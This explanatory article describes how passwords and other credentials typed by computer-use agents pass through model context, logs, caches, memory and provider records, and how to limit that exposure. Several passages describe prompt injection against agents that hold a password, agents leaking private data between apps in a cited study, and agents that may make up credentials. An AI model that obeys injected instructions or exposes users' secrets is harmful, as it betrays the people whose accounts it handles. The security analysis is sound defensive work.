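# Passwords in the context of computer-use agents: how typed credentials get there, what can go wrong, and how to keep them out

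## How a computer-use agent sees a screen and types

A computer-use agent is a language model connected to software that lets it see a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. Because it uses the same windows and web pages as a person, it can operate programs that have no other interface. Many of those programs require a password. To type one, the model has to produce it as text, so the risk to the password depends largely on where that text goes.

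A bookkeeper might ask an agent to sign in to a supplier's portal and download the November invoices. Such requests are ordinary. In *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, an announcement from Claude's maker, Anthropic, one of the two sample jobs for the new browser is collecting a month's invoices from a vendor portal. The sample tasks in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* include signing in to a utility account and reconciling invoices in accounting software.

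### Once round the loop

The model only reads and writes. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "click here" or "type this text". The harness, which is the program around the model, executes the request and returns the result to the model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own, even when Anthropic designed the tool.

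The set of possible calls is small. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 17 calls, including ones to take a screenshot, click, press a key and type a string. OpenAI's equivalent tool, which works with GPT-6.2 Sol, has nine. Both companies measure a model's input and output in tokens, the units in which it processes text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and for Claude it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A random password probably breaks into more tokens than ordinary English text of the same length, because long tokens mostly cover common strings.

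For the invoice task, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the bookkeeper's instruction, along with descriptions of the tools. Anthropic's descriptions take up about 4,500 tokens.
2. The model has no view of the screen yet, so it asks for a screenshot. OpenAI tells developers that the first call may contain nothing else.
3. The harness captures the screen and sends back the image, which shows the portal's login page.
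4. The model replies with a short batch of calls: click at a point inside the username box, type the username, take another screenshot. It gives the point in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the image it received.
5. The harness performs the calls in order and reports on each one. For a click or a typed string, a bare "OK" is enough. For the screenshot, it returns the new image.
6. The model reads the results and writes its next calls. It carries on through the password box, the menus and the download buttons until it answers in plain text instead of calling a tool, and there the harness stops.

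The "OK" in step 5 means only that the harness sent the keystrokes. They go to whatever has keyboard focus, which could be a search field if the click missed the username box. Anthropic therefore tells developers to halt a batch at the first failed action. But a misplaced click does not count as a failure, and the mistake is visible only in the next screenshot. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

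Batching actions also complicates supervision. An agent can click, type a string and press Enter in one turn, so a harness that asks a person to approve important steps has to ask before each action, because asking between turns may be too late.

A harness can be a few dozen lines of a developer's own code or a large product. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announces a service in which OpenAI runs the harness for its customers. The harness manages the context, sends tool calls to a separate computer and collects the results.

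### Why each step reads everything again

The context is everything the model has received or written so far in a task, including the user's instruction, the tool descriptions, every screenshot still on file and every tool call the model has made. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, which is an apt comparison, though the model has no other memory of the task. Training has taught the model what login pages tend to look like, but not about this supplier, this username or what happened on the screen a minute ago, and working on the task does not change the model. If the harness leaves something out of the next request, the model has no access to it.

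This is why each step starts from the beginning. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and developers create a conversation by appending the earlier messages to each new request. OpenAI can also keep the history on its own servers, so that the harness sends only the latest result, but the earlier tokens are still part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills for them at every step.

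The repetition adds up quickly. Suppose the invoice task takes 30 steps, each ending in a screenshot of 1,500 tokens, which is within the range of 1,000 to 1,800 that Anthropic gives. If the harness discards nothing, the model's input holds one screenshot after the first step, two after the second and 30 after the last. Altogether it processes

1 + 2 + … + 30 = (30 × 31) / 2 = 465 screenshots,

or about 700,000 tokens, although the harness captured only 30 images. The same arithmetic applies to a short string. A password that the model types at step 5 is in its input at each of the 25 steps that follow, including those where it is only clicking download buttons.

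The harness doesn't have to drop that string, either. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models accept a context of up to a million tokens, and the invoice task ends with well under a tenth of that. Harnesses for longer tasks do trim the context. Some clear old screenshots but keep the text of earlier tool calls. Others compact the context by replacing its older part with a summary, which may or may not include the string.

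The browser stores its session separately from the model's context. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a lost browser session or login. Similarly, once the portal has accepted the password, the browser stays signed in regardless of what the context contains. The password in the context then serves no purpose unless the portal requires it again.

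### Screenshots, page text and scripts

The loop above uses only screenshots, which works with almost any program a person can operate. But it is slow, and it loses some detail because harnesses shrink large images before sending them to the model. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose 3456 by 2234 pixel screen is reduced to roughly 1372 by 887. The model can zoom in on one region if small print becomes illegible.

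Agents that work inside a browser can also read the page as text. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can request the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen-reading software. The tree represents a login page as a few lines of text, one of which might describe a textbox labelled "Password" and give its reference number. Claude can use that number to click the textbox instead of estimating its coordinates from a screenshot. Reading the tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot does. For content the tree does not describe, such as a remote desktop shown inside a web page, Claude still needs screenshots and coordinates.

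The third kind of agent writes scripts, a method OpenAI now recommends for GPT-6 Astra. The model writes a short program and the harness runs it, so one call can fill in a form, loop through 40 invoices and return a list of file names. Anthropic's browser tool can also run JavaScript in a page, but only if a developer enables it.

A screenshot of a filled-in password box normally shows a row of dots, but a script can read the characters behind the dots and return them to the model as text.

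Whichever method the agent uses, words from the web page end up in the same context as the bookkeeper's instruction. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because the model cannot always tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

On a supplier's portal, a stranger's instructions could appear in a message from another customer or in the notes field of an invoice. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a page even when they conflict with the developer's. It trains its models to resist such instructions and runs classifiers (smaller programs that flag suspicious content) on what the tools return, but still advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data.

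### Whose computer the agent uses

Developers usually give an agent a virtual machine or a container, which is a sealed-off computer that exists only in software. Anthropic's sample version is a small Linux desktop with Firefox installed. The developer controls this environment and keeps its records, though every screenshot and tool call also passes through the model provider. A new machine isn't signed in to any accounts, so someone has to supply the portal's password. Developers can also rent a browser, such as the one in Cloudflare's *Browser*, which stays open between an agent's turns and keeps its cookies and login.

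In the second arrangement, the company that provides the model also hosts the browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which comes with most of OpenAI's paid plans, runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It has its own cookies and no access to the passwords saved in the user's browser. The first time it reaches the portal, the bookkeeper has to sign in through a form that OpenAI keeps out of the model's view. The bookkeeper then stays signed in until the session expires or they clear it, so they may not need to enter a password again for the December invoices.

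The agent can also work on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude asks permission before it uses each application, but its screenshots include whatever is visible in the ones it may use, so it can read a password in a note that is open there. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular Chrome, on sites where the user is already signed in, and Anthropic has a similar extension. If the bookkeeper signed in to the portal that morning, the agent may never see the login page.

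As a compromise, both companies also offer a browser built into their desktop apps. It runs on the user's machine but keeps its cookies separate from those of the user's own browser. Anthropic lets users copy their existing logins into its built-in browser site by site, but excludes banking, email and single sign-on sites (whose login opens many other accounts) unless the user chooses to include them.

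### What the agent may have to prove

A credential is anything that proves the right to enter an account. The invoice task needs a password and quite possibly a one-time code, and variations on the task may need other credentials. A portal might let programs fetch invoices directly if they send an API key, a long string that identifies the customer's software. If the bookkeeper also wants the invoices paid, the agent may need a card number, which deserves the same care because it authorises a payment. After any successful login, the portal gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password.

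These differ a good deal in what they are worth to someone who copies them.

| Credential | What a person with a copy can do |
|---|---|
| Password | Sign in repeatedly until the owner changes it, unless the site also demands a code or a familiar device |
| One-time code | Sign in once at most, and only by using the code before the agent does and before it expires, often within a minute or a few |
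| API key | Use it repeatedly until it expires or the owner revokes it, usually with no second check |
| Card number | Buy things online until the bank cancels the card, generally with the expiry date and security code, and sometimes only after the cardholder confirms |
| Session cookie | Act as the signed-in user until the session ends, with no password or code, unless the site ties the cookie to one device |

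A one-time code in last week's records is harmless, while a password or API key in the same records may still work. But an authenticator app calculates its codes from a secret, and anyone who copies that secret can produce valid codes indefinitely. An agent that generates its own codes needs some form of access to the secret.

The session cookie is the only one of these credentials that the agent never has to type. It does not appear on the screen, so an agent limited to screenshots will not normally see it, but an agent that writes scripts might. OpenAI's sample code for GPT-6 Astra lets the model control the browser through Playwright, a browser-automation library, and a single Playwright command returns every cookie the browser holds.

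## How a typed password enters the context

A typed password has to appear in the model's context because the call that types a string must contain that string. By contrast, a session cookie can keep an agent logged in without the model ever reading it.

### A call that takes literal text

Anthropic names the call `type` and gives it a single field, `text`, for the text to enter at the current keyboard focus. OpenAI's version is nearly identical. In its example, the model searches for penguins with an action whose text is "penguin". The harness passes the text on unchanged. OpenAI's sample code for a Linux desktop, for example, sends it to xdotool, a utility that simulates key presses.

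Suppose the password for the supplier's portal is `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe`. The model writes it one token at a time, perhaps `Tam`, then `arisk`, then a hyphen, and each token joins the context before the model predicts the next. The login fails if any of the 18 characters is wrong, and the model cannot have learned the password in training because only the bookkeeper knows it, so the model needs something to copy from. By the time the password is in the box, it is therefore normally in the context twice, once where the model read it and once where the model wrote it.

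A model can sometimes enter a password without having read it first. When an agent registers a new account, the model can make up a password. If the password is already on the clipboard, the model can paste it with Ctrl+V without the password entering its context. It could also try a common default such as "admin", although OpenAI tells developers that a model should never guess sensitive data and should use only values that the user has provided or authorised. For an existing account, that rule more or less requires the model to have the password first.

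Developers can't change the format of Anthropic's `type` call, which is built into the model. They can add their own tools alongside it, or write a harness that replaces a placeholder with the real password before typing it.

Other tools for operating a browser also require the model to write out the text it types. Snyk, a software-security company, ran an automated audit of a published skill that lets a model control a browser (*playwright-mcp*, 2026). A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that people can add to their agents. This skill's typing call takes a reference to a box on the page and the text to put there. Snyk rated the skill a high risk because that format would force the model to write any password or API key verbatim. The same problem would apply to `type` in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, which also takes the text as part of the call.

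### Where the model reads it first

A typed password usually enters the context through the prompt. Anthropic advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data, but on the same page it tells those who need Claude to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, inside XML tags such as `<robot_credentials>`. It adds that logging in makes a bad outcome from prompt injection more likely, and asks developers to read its guidance on prompt injection before they provide any login details.

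These two pieces of advice conflict unless the second is a fallback for developers who have decided to accept the risk. The tags are ordinary text that helps the model find the username and password in the prompt, and they provide no protection. The word "robot" suggests a separate account made for the agent, which would limit the damage from a leak, but a developer could also put the bookkeeper's own password there.

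OpenAI's advice to developers mostly covers when the model may use a password. It lists passwords, one-time codes and API keys as sensitive data, and counts typing them into a form as transmitting them to a third party, even before anyone presses "Submit". The agent should therefore ask the user first, unless the user has already approved that specific use. Logging in to a site the user asked it to visit can count as approved. A confirmation like this can stop a password from reaching the wrong website, but the model has already read the password by then. If the harness asks for confirmation only after receiving the finished `type` call, the model has also written the password in that call.

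Moving the password out of the prompt and into a store doesn't keep it out of the context if a model then fetches it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web systems in which several agents divide up the work, includes the instructions for an agent that only logs in. The agent retrieves stored credentials with one tool and enters them with another, which takes the identifier of a box and the value to put in it. The instructions forbid the agent to pass credentials to any other agent or repeat them in any form, even encoded. If someone asks what it just typed, it must answer only "Credential injected."

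This keeps the password out of the contexts of the agents that browse the supplier's site, provided the login agent obeys its instructions. But the login agent still has to read the password from the first tool and write it out for the second. Its instructions also include two warnings never to make up credentials, which suggests that the designers had seen models do so or expected them to.

### The invoice login, copy by copy

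This example repeats the invoice task, with the password in the prompt and a harness built from Anthropic's sample code. The count includes only copies of the password in the context.

| Point in the task | What joins the context | Copies so far |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The instruction to download the November invoices, then the username and `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` inside the credentials tags | 1 |
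| First screenshot | A picture of the empty login page | 1 |
| Reasoning | A remark such as "the password is `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe`, so I'll click the lower box and enter it" | 2 |
| Type action | A `type` call with `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` as its text | 3 |
| Result of the type action | `typed: Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` | 4 |
| Next screenshot | The password box, showing 18 dots | 4 |

This method necessarily puts one copy of the password in the request and another in the type action. The copy in the request is there from the start, so the password is already in the agent's context when it reads any pages it visits before the portal.

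Models often reason through a step in writing before they act, and this reasoning may repeat the password. A developer can ask them not to mention secrets but can't be sure they will comply. Anthropic's current models leave the text of their reasoning out of their responses by default, so searching the responses for `Tamarisk` won't find a copy in the reasoning, even though Claude Opus 5.5 keeps using that reasoning at later steps.

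The fourth copy is a side effect of the sample code. The harness only needs to reply "OK", but the example function in Anthropic's documentation returns the word "typed" followed by the whole string. This is harmless for a search term, but a developer who copies the function and then adds a login gets an extra copy of every password. The developer can remove it by changing one line. OpenAI's computer tool avoids the problem because the harness answers a batch of actions with a screenshot instead of text.

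If the portal rejects the login and the agent tries again, the second attempt adds more copies of the password to the context, through another type action, another echo and possibly more reasoning about what went wrong. Anthropic's sample code also makes copies outside the context. Its example logging function records each action's parameters and result, so a single line of the log would contain the password twice. How long these copies last depends on the harness and the model provider.

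### The same login as a script

With the script-writing method that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, there need not be a type action at all. The model writes its program into a function's one argument, `code`. In JavaScript, the line that fills in the password might be:

`await page.getByLabel("Password").fill("Tamarisk-4471-Oboe");`

Using a script moves the password from the `text` field of one tool call into the body of another. The model still has to write out the password, and the script containing it stays in the context like any other tool call.

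OpenAI's sample code for script-writing agents prints each script in the developer's terminal and waits for someone to type "yes" before running it. This is a sensible check, but it puts the password on the screen and in any record of that terminal. Variables can also persist from one script to the next, so the model could save the password under a name such as `portalPassword` and use only the name from then on. This would leave fewer copies in the context, but the environment that runs the scripts would also hold the password, and any later script could print it.

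A script could also load the password from a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system makes available to programs), and then the model would need only the name. But OpenAI's sample environments leave little to load. OpenAI advises developers to start the browser with no environment variables from the host computer and not to give the container access to personal files or credentials. This protects well against an agent that searches for secrets, but a developer who follows the samples and wants the agent to log in has no obvious place to put the password except the prompt.

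### What a screenshot adds

Browsers show the contents of a password box as dots or asterisks. *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, from the widely used web developer reference MDN, explains that this is to prevent people near the user from reading the password. The dots also hide the password from a model, which can learn at most the password's length from a screenshot of the filled box.

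Even when a password field displays dots, a screenshot can capture some or all of the password without an attacker being involved. Some browsers briefly show each character before covering it, so a screenshot could catch one. More importantly, many login pages and some browsers have a button that shows the whole password. An agent could plausibly press it to check what it typed, as a careful person might after a failed login. Anthropic suggests telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate whether it got the right result, but dots can't confirm that the right characters were entered.

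Whether a password box shows a reveal button can depend on how the password was entered. *Revealing Passwords* (2020), by a Microsoft Edge engineer, explains that Edge removes its eye icon when the browser's own password manager has filled the box, when a script has changed the contents, or when focus has moved elsewhere. The icon can return only after the user has emptied the box. It is therefore available mainly for passwords that someone has just typed, and a browser treats a computer-use agent's simulated keystrokes as typing. Websites that supply their own button can set their own rules.

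If the agent's click misses the password box and focus stays on the username box, `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` appears after the bookkeeper's email address in plain text instead of dots, and the next screenshot shows it.

Other credentials are often visible by design. One-time codes usually appear in clear text, both in the message or app that supplies them and in the box where the user enters them. Websites generally display a new API key in full so that the customer can copy it, and some keep displaying it afterward. In 2026, a user reported that the settings page for WordPress's AI features showed the API key unmasked, so anyone watching a shared screen could read it. An agent that opened the page to change an unrelated setting would receive the key in its next screenshot.

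A password is also harder to remove from a screenshot than from text. Browser Use, a library for building browser agents, can replace known secrets with labels in the text it returns to the model, including secrets that are reversed or encoded. It doesn't redact screenshots, so if a secret is visible in a box on the page, the model receives it in the image.

### Reading behind the dots

The dots hide the password only on the screen. The browser needs the real characters to send them to the website, so it keeps them in the box's `value` property, where any script running in the page can read them. MDN demonstrates this with a password box for a Social Security number and a few lines of JavaScript that display the number underneath as the user types.

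Scripts can still read password boxes, fifteen years after members of a web-standards mailing list discussed the issue. Gregor (2011), in *&lt;input type="password"&gt;... restrict reading value from JS?*, was replying to a suggestion from another member, Alex Vincent, who observed that scripts had already been able to do this for more than ten years with hardly a complaint.

Software that reads the page through the accessibility system gets a masked value instead of the password, because a screen reader might otherwise speak the password aloud. Chromium's *Improve accessibility test for input type=password* describes a test to check that the browser engine behind Chrome and Edge replaces the value with bullets in its accessibility tree. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, has a similar test that passes only if the accessibility value of a password box is four bullets. Microsoft's *UI Automation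 Support for the Edit Control Type* is stricter and requires Windows programs to return an error when software requests the value of a box marked as a password.

Whether a page-reading tool gives the model dots or the password depends on which data it reads. A tool that passes on the browser's accessibility tree should return dots, while one that reads the `value` of every form field returns the password unless its developer excluded password fields. A vendor could reasonably describe either tool to a customer as "reading the page".

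The accessibility route can also fail. Microsoft's rule works only if the program's developer has marked the box as a password field. WebKit fixed a bug (CVE-2023-32359) in which the text of a password box could appear in the description of a different element. The developers' test for the bug uses a button that takes its label from the password box.

If the model typed the password itself, reading it back only adds another copy to the context. Reading it matters more when the bookkeeper typed the password or the browser's password manager filled it in, and the agent takes over before the form is submitted. An agent limited to screenshots sees dots, but an agent that can run scripts in the page can read the password. The Edge engineer points out that people can do this too. Removing the eye icon stops a passer-by from clicking it, but anyone at the keyboard can still get the password with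 the browser's developer tools or a line of JavaScript in the address bar.

An agent could do this without meaning to steal anything. If a login keeps failing, printing the contents of every field in the form is an obvious way to find out why.

### Secrets that arrive unasked

Passwords and other secrets also enter the context during tasks unrelated to logging in, because a model reads whatever its tools return.

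Credentials can enter the context when an agent opens a file. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the user asks for a form to be filled in with details from a text file. The request contains nothing secret, but the file may contain a card number with its security code, a Social Security number or account login details, and the agent has to open it to find the relevant lines. The forms in these tests are fraudulent, but the details would be in the context even if the forms were genuine. Opening files is routine for agents that use the whole computer. In its first code example for computer use, Anthropic gives Claude a text editor and a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, and notes that Claude typically uses them together.

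Email can also expose credentials. If the portal sends the bookkeeper a one-time code, the agent may open the inbox to fetch it, and the same screenshot can show a password-reset link for a different account. A reset link is itself a credential, since whoever opens it first can usually choose the new password. On the bookkeeper's own computer, the agent might also capture an open password manager entry or a notification with a code in it.

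Secrets can also come from programs that the agent runs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for Google Workspace that printed two access tokens (strings that let software into the user's account) in its normal output. A developer testing the script alone would have seen them only in a terminal, but an agent's harness passes a program's output to the model, so each run put both tokens in the context. Snyk found a skill for a prediction market that has the agent register for an account and tells it to save the new API key immediately, because the site shows it only once. In this case the agent obtains the credential itself, and the model is the first to read it.

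*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested how readily 15 agents carry information from one program into another. The scenarios involved email, calendars and to-do lists, and a task in one place could draw in private information from another where it did not belong. Twelve of the agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. The study covers private information in general and gives no rate for passwords. Since an agent can only leak what it has read, these agents had evidently read a good deal that their tasks did not require.

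### How common the practice is

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) scanned 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the AI assistant OpenClaw. It found 283 (7.1%) that instruct agents to handle secrets in ways that expose them, such as passing API keys, passwords or card numbers through the model's context in plain text. Snyk describes these as functional skills, not malware.

One of them, a skill for buying things on Amazon, has the agent ask for the customer's card number, expiry date and security code, and write all three into a command that sends them to a payment company. The model and the company that runs it therefore receive the card details, even if the skill's own service never does, as the customer is told in the skill's sample conversation. After the first purchase, the agent offers to save the full card details for next time.

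The 7.1% figure comes from an automated scanner that combines AI models with fixed rules. Snyk's staff checked only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand. In a companion post about the same scan, Snyk (2026) reports no false positives among 100 popular skills, but that result covers only the detectors it rates as critical, and the post rates insecure handling of credentials one level lower. Snyk also sells products that look for such flaws. Still, the practice isn't confined to obscure skills, since the scanner flagged 5 of the 100 popular ones, which came from a different marketplace.

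Chen and colleagues did more checking and found a lower figure. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on another marketplace, SkillsMP, and searched the text and code for signs of credentials. They ran the 3,156 suspicious skills in a sealed environment with fake credentials, each marked so they could trace it if it leaked. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that still looked suspicious and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. The leaks were careless in 437 of those skills and malicious in 83.

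The carelessly written skills had 1,371 flaws, of which 1,007 (73.5%) exposed information, mostly through debugging messages that developers had forgotten to remove. Because the harness feeds printed output to the model, a leftover message puts the credential in the context each time the skill runs. Such flaws appeared in 352 skills, about one in 50 of the sample.

The two percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted a credential as leaked only if it went somewhere that the skill had not declared or did not need. They classed 907 of the reviewed skills as benign, typically because the skill openly sent a credential to the service that required it. A skill that openly tells the agent to put a password in a command could therefore pass their review and fail Snyk's. Snyk's definition is closer to measuring how often secrets go through the context, and 3.1% is probably an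 underestimate.

Most of these skills work through commands and APIs, so neither scan shows how often agents type passwords into login pages. In one case, a Snyk audit on 15 March 2026 found that the sign-in instructions for a skill also named playwright-mcp explicitly tell the agent to type the username and a plain-text password into the page. Close to 100% of agents that sign in this way pass the password through the context, because the typing call requires it. These studies did not count how many logins happen this way, or how many people sign in themselves before the agent starts.

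## Where copies of the password are kept and who can read them

Copies of a typed password usually stay in the context for the rest of the task. Others end up in logs and on the model provider's servers, where some can remain for years after the task ends.

### Counting the readings

Suppose a task takes T requests to the model, and the model types the password in its response to request k. A copy in the prompt is part of every request, so the model reads it T times. A copy made at typing joins the context after request k, so the model reads it T − k times. With one copy in the prompt and c copies made at typing, the number of readings is

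T + c(T − k).

Take an invoice task of 40 requests in which the model types the password in its fifth response. If the harness echoes typed text, as Anthropic's sample code does, c is 2 (the type action and the echo), which gives

40 + 2 × (40 − 5) = 40 + 70 = 110 readings.

The model does only five of those readings up to the point where it types the password. The other 105 happen afterward, while it opens menus and downloads invoices. A harness that answers "OK" instead of repeating the typed password avoids 35 of them. If the model writes the password in its reasoning in the same response as the type action, that copy adds 35 readings.

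The number of copies matters, even though rereading a password doesn't leak it. Every page the agent opens after the login is in the same context as three copies of the password, so an attacker who injects an instruction into any of those pages can try to make the agent reveal it. A developer who records each request in full stores the password 110 times, plus once more in the recorded response.

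Keeping the history on the provider's servers doesn't change the count, but the provider then holds its own copy of the conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes one way to do this. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar feature called message threads. Anthropic keeps each thread encrypted in memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use.

### What caching, clearing and summarising leave behind

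Developers have several ways to make a long context cheaper or shorter. Most of them leave a typed password where it is, because their purpose is to save money and keep the model focused. This is what happens to the three copies in the invoice task with Anthropic's tools:

| Method | Copy in the prompt | Type action | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Removing old screenshots | Stays | Stays | Stays |
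| Clearing tool results, default settings | Stays | Stays | Goes, once the context is long enough |
| Clearing tool results and tool inputs | Stays | Goes, once the context is long enough | Goes, once the context is long enough |
| Replacing the history with a summary | Goes, unless the summary repeats it | Goes, unless the summary repeats it | Goes, unless the summary repeats it |

Prompt caching stores the calculations a model has already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. OpenAI, which turns caching on by default, says the cache holds key-value tensors, which are arrays of numbers computed from the tokens, and not the tokens themselves. The model uses these tensors to refer back to earlier text, so it can copy out a cached password as easily as one it has just processed.

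According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, cached entries are kept only in memory and last at least five minutes, or an hour if the developer pays more. Developers can't clear them by hand. OpenAI keeps entries from its newer models for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer chooses. OpenAI's *Your data* says the company may store the cached tensors in encrypted form on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

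OpenAI also warns of cache-hit probing, in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for signs that the cache already holds a match. It suggests preventing this by giving each customer of an application a separate cache key. A match requires the whole beginning of the prompt to be identical, so an attacker would generally have to guess the rest of the prompt and the entire password at once. Guessing `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` this way is hopeless, but someone who knew the prompt's wording might be able to confirm a guess at a weak password.

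Old screenshots use far more context than typed text, so harnesses often remove them. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and removing the rest every 25 turns. This leaves the type action, including the password, in the context. Pruning helps only if a screenshot showed the password in plain text, and that screenshot might stay in the context for another 25 turns first.

Clearing old tool results removes any result that repeats the password, but by default it leaves the tool call that typed it, which also contains the password. The feature described in Anthropic's *Context editing* starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It replaces the oldest tool results with a note that they have been removed, and keeps the three most recent tool uses. It removes the calls as well only if `clear_tool_inputs` is set to true, and the default is false. LangChain, a library for building agents,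 uses the same default in *ClearToolUsesEdit*.

With the default threshold, the invoice task would probably end before any clearing began. Forty screenshots of 1,500 tokens each come to 60,000 tokens, and the tool descriptions add about 4,500. To remove the password, a developer would have to lower the threshold and set `clear_tool_inputs` to true. The copy in the prompt would still remain, because this feature clears only tool calls and their results.

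The edits don't clear the harness's copy either. Anthropic makes them on its own servers before the prompt reaches the model, and tells developers to keep managing their full history as usual. The harness therefore keeps sending the password to Anthropic even after the edits remove it from the model's prompt. According to Agno, another framework for building agents, its database also stores the session history independently of these edits.

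Anthropic has a separate setting for clearing the model's reasoning. It keeps the reasoning from a chosen number of recent turns, with a minimum of one. A message that contains only tool results doesn't start a new turn, so all 40 requests of the invoice task belong to the same turn, and a password in the model's reasoning stays until the bookkeeper sends another message.

A harness could also edit its own history after the login and replace the password wherever it occurs. This is probably the most thorough method, but the cache no longer matches from the first changed token onward, and with Claude Opus 5.5 an edit can invalidate all the reasoning that came after it. If the harness makes the edit immediately after the login, it loses about five steps of reasoning, which seems a small loss. But if the portal later signs the agent out, someone has to supply the password again because the model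 no longer has it.

### Summaries and memory

Summarising a long context can remove even the copy in the prompt. In Anthropic's software development kit, the summary replaces the entire message history, including the bookkeeper's original request. A password in the system prompt would remain, because the harness sends those standing instructions separately.

The model determines whether the password goes into the summary. Anthropic's default instructions are to include the user's request, the current state of the work, next steps and "domain-specific details that aren't obvious", and to err on the side of including anything that would prevent repeated work. They don't mention passwords. A model following them might well include the login, since it couldn't sign in again without it. Developers can supply their own instructions that forbid this. They can also use a cheaper model for the summary,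 in which case a second model receives the password too.

An agent with memory can carry the password into later tasks. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude write notes to files and read them in a later session. If a developer also has tool results cleared from the context, Claude receives a warning as the context approaches the clearing threshold, so that it can save important information first. An agent that downloads invoices every month could reasonably decide that the portal's password is important and save it, so a password the bookkeeper mentioned only in November would still be available in December. The files stay in the developer's own storage until the developer deletes them.

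Users of finished products may have less control. OpenAI's dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security-news article, dots share memories with ChatGPT, and users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete the memories a dot already has. A user who pasted a password into a chat would have no way to check whether the dot had remembered it, so the practical remedy would be to change the password.

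### Logs, traces and replays

Anthropic states that all screenshots, keyboard inputs and files from a computer-use session are "captured and stored in your environment, not by Anthropic", so the developer decides where most of the lasting copies go. These include the action log, where Anthropic's example function records typed passwords. Anthropic also tells developers to review their logs carefully, and whoever does so may see those passwords.

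A trace is a more detailed record of a run, which can include every request, response and tool call. Developers often send traces to an outside monitoring service. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports them in OpenTelemetry, a common format. It says the receiving service's retention and access rules apply after delivery. If the traces contain full prompts, everyone with access to the monitoring service can search them for passwords.

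A password left out of the prompt can still end up in the records. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon Nova Act*, which covers Amazon's service for building browser agents, recommends that developers leave passwords out of the agent's instructions and send them directly to the browser through Playwright. But it adds that AWS could still collect such information in screenshots if it is visible while the agent is working. A normal password box shows only dots, so this mostly affects one-time codes, card numbers and passwords typed into the wrong box.

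Anthropic's sample container opens network ports through which a person can watch the agent's desktop live and control it. This is useful for supervision, but anyone else who can reach those ports can also see what the agent types, including a password if the field doesn't mask it.

Session replay lets people watch an agent's run afterward. Microsoft offers it in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, so that a company can find out why an agent made an unexpected change. A replay combines screenshots with a log of each action's type, coordinates, time and context. It also lists the websites, applications and credentials the agent used, and staff can export it for an audit. Companies can keep these records for seven days or longer, with no upper limit, and can send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product.

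Microsoft offers three levels of logging: all data, data without screenshots, and minimal. Leaving out screenshots usually does little to protect a typed password, because they show it as dots. The risk is in any log that includes the text of a type action, and Microsoft doesn't specify in its announcement whether the action log does. Microsoft does say that the credentials companies store in Copilot Studio are never exposed to the model, so an agent that uses them should have no password to write in a type action.

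### How long providers keep transcripts

The model provider receives the password with every request, whatever the developer does with the logs. These were the two companies' rules for developers and businesses in 2026:

| Record | How long the provider keeps it | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, most models | Not kept by default, or up to 30 days (see below) | November and June 2026 |
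| Claude API, Mythos and Fable models | 30 days | From 9 June 2026 |
| Claude conversations that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years | November 2026 |
| Conversations attached to feedback or bug reports to Anthropic | 5 years | June 2026 |
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, saved responses | 30 days by default | November 2026 |
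| OpenAI API, conversation objects and Agents API data | Until the developer deletes them | November 2026 |

For ordinary API use, Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default. But its *How long do you store my organization's data?* says data is deleted automatically within 30 days, and *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* gives the same limit for screenshots. These statements don't strictly conflict, but Anthropic labels one of its settings "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", so a developer without a special agreement should probably assume 30 days.

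Developers can stop OpenAI's API from saving responses by setting `store` to false, but the abuse-monitoring logs may still contain prompts and responses. The longest-lived copies are in conversation objects, which store tool calls as well as messages. A type action containing a password could therefore remain for years if nobody deletes the conversation.

In businesses that use finished products, administrators may also be able to read the password. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. These include transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, including those in Cowork and Claude Code, which are available for six years unless the organisation sets a different period. If the bookkeeper gave Cowork the portal password in November 2026, the employer might be able to retrieve it in 2032.

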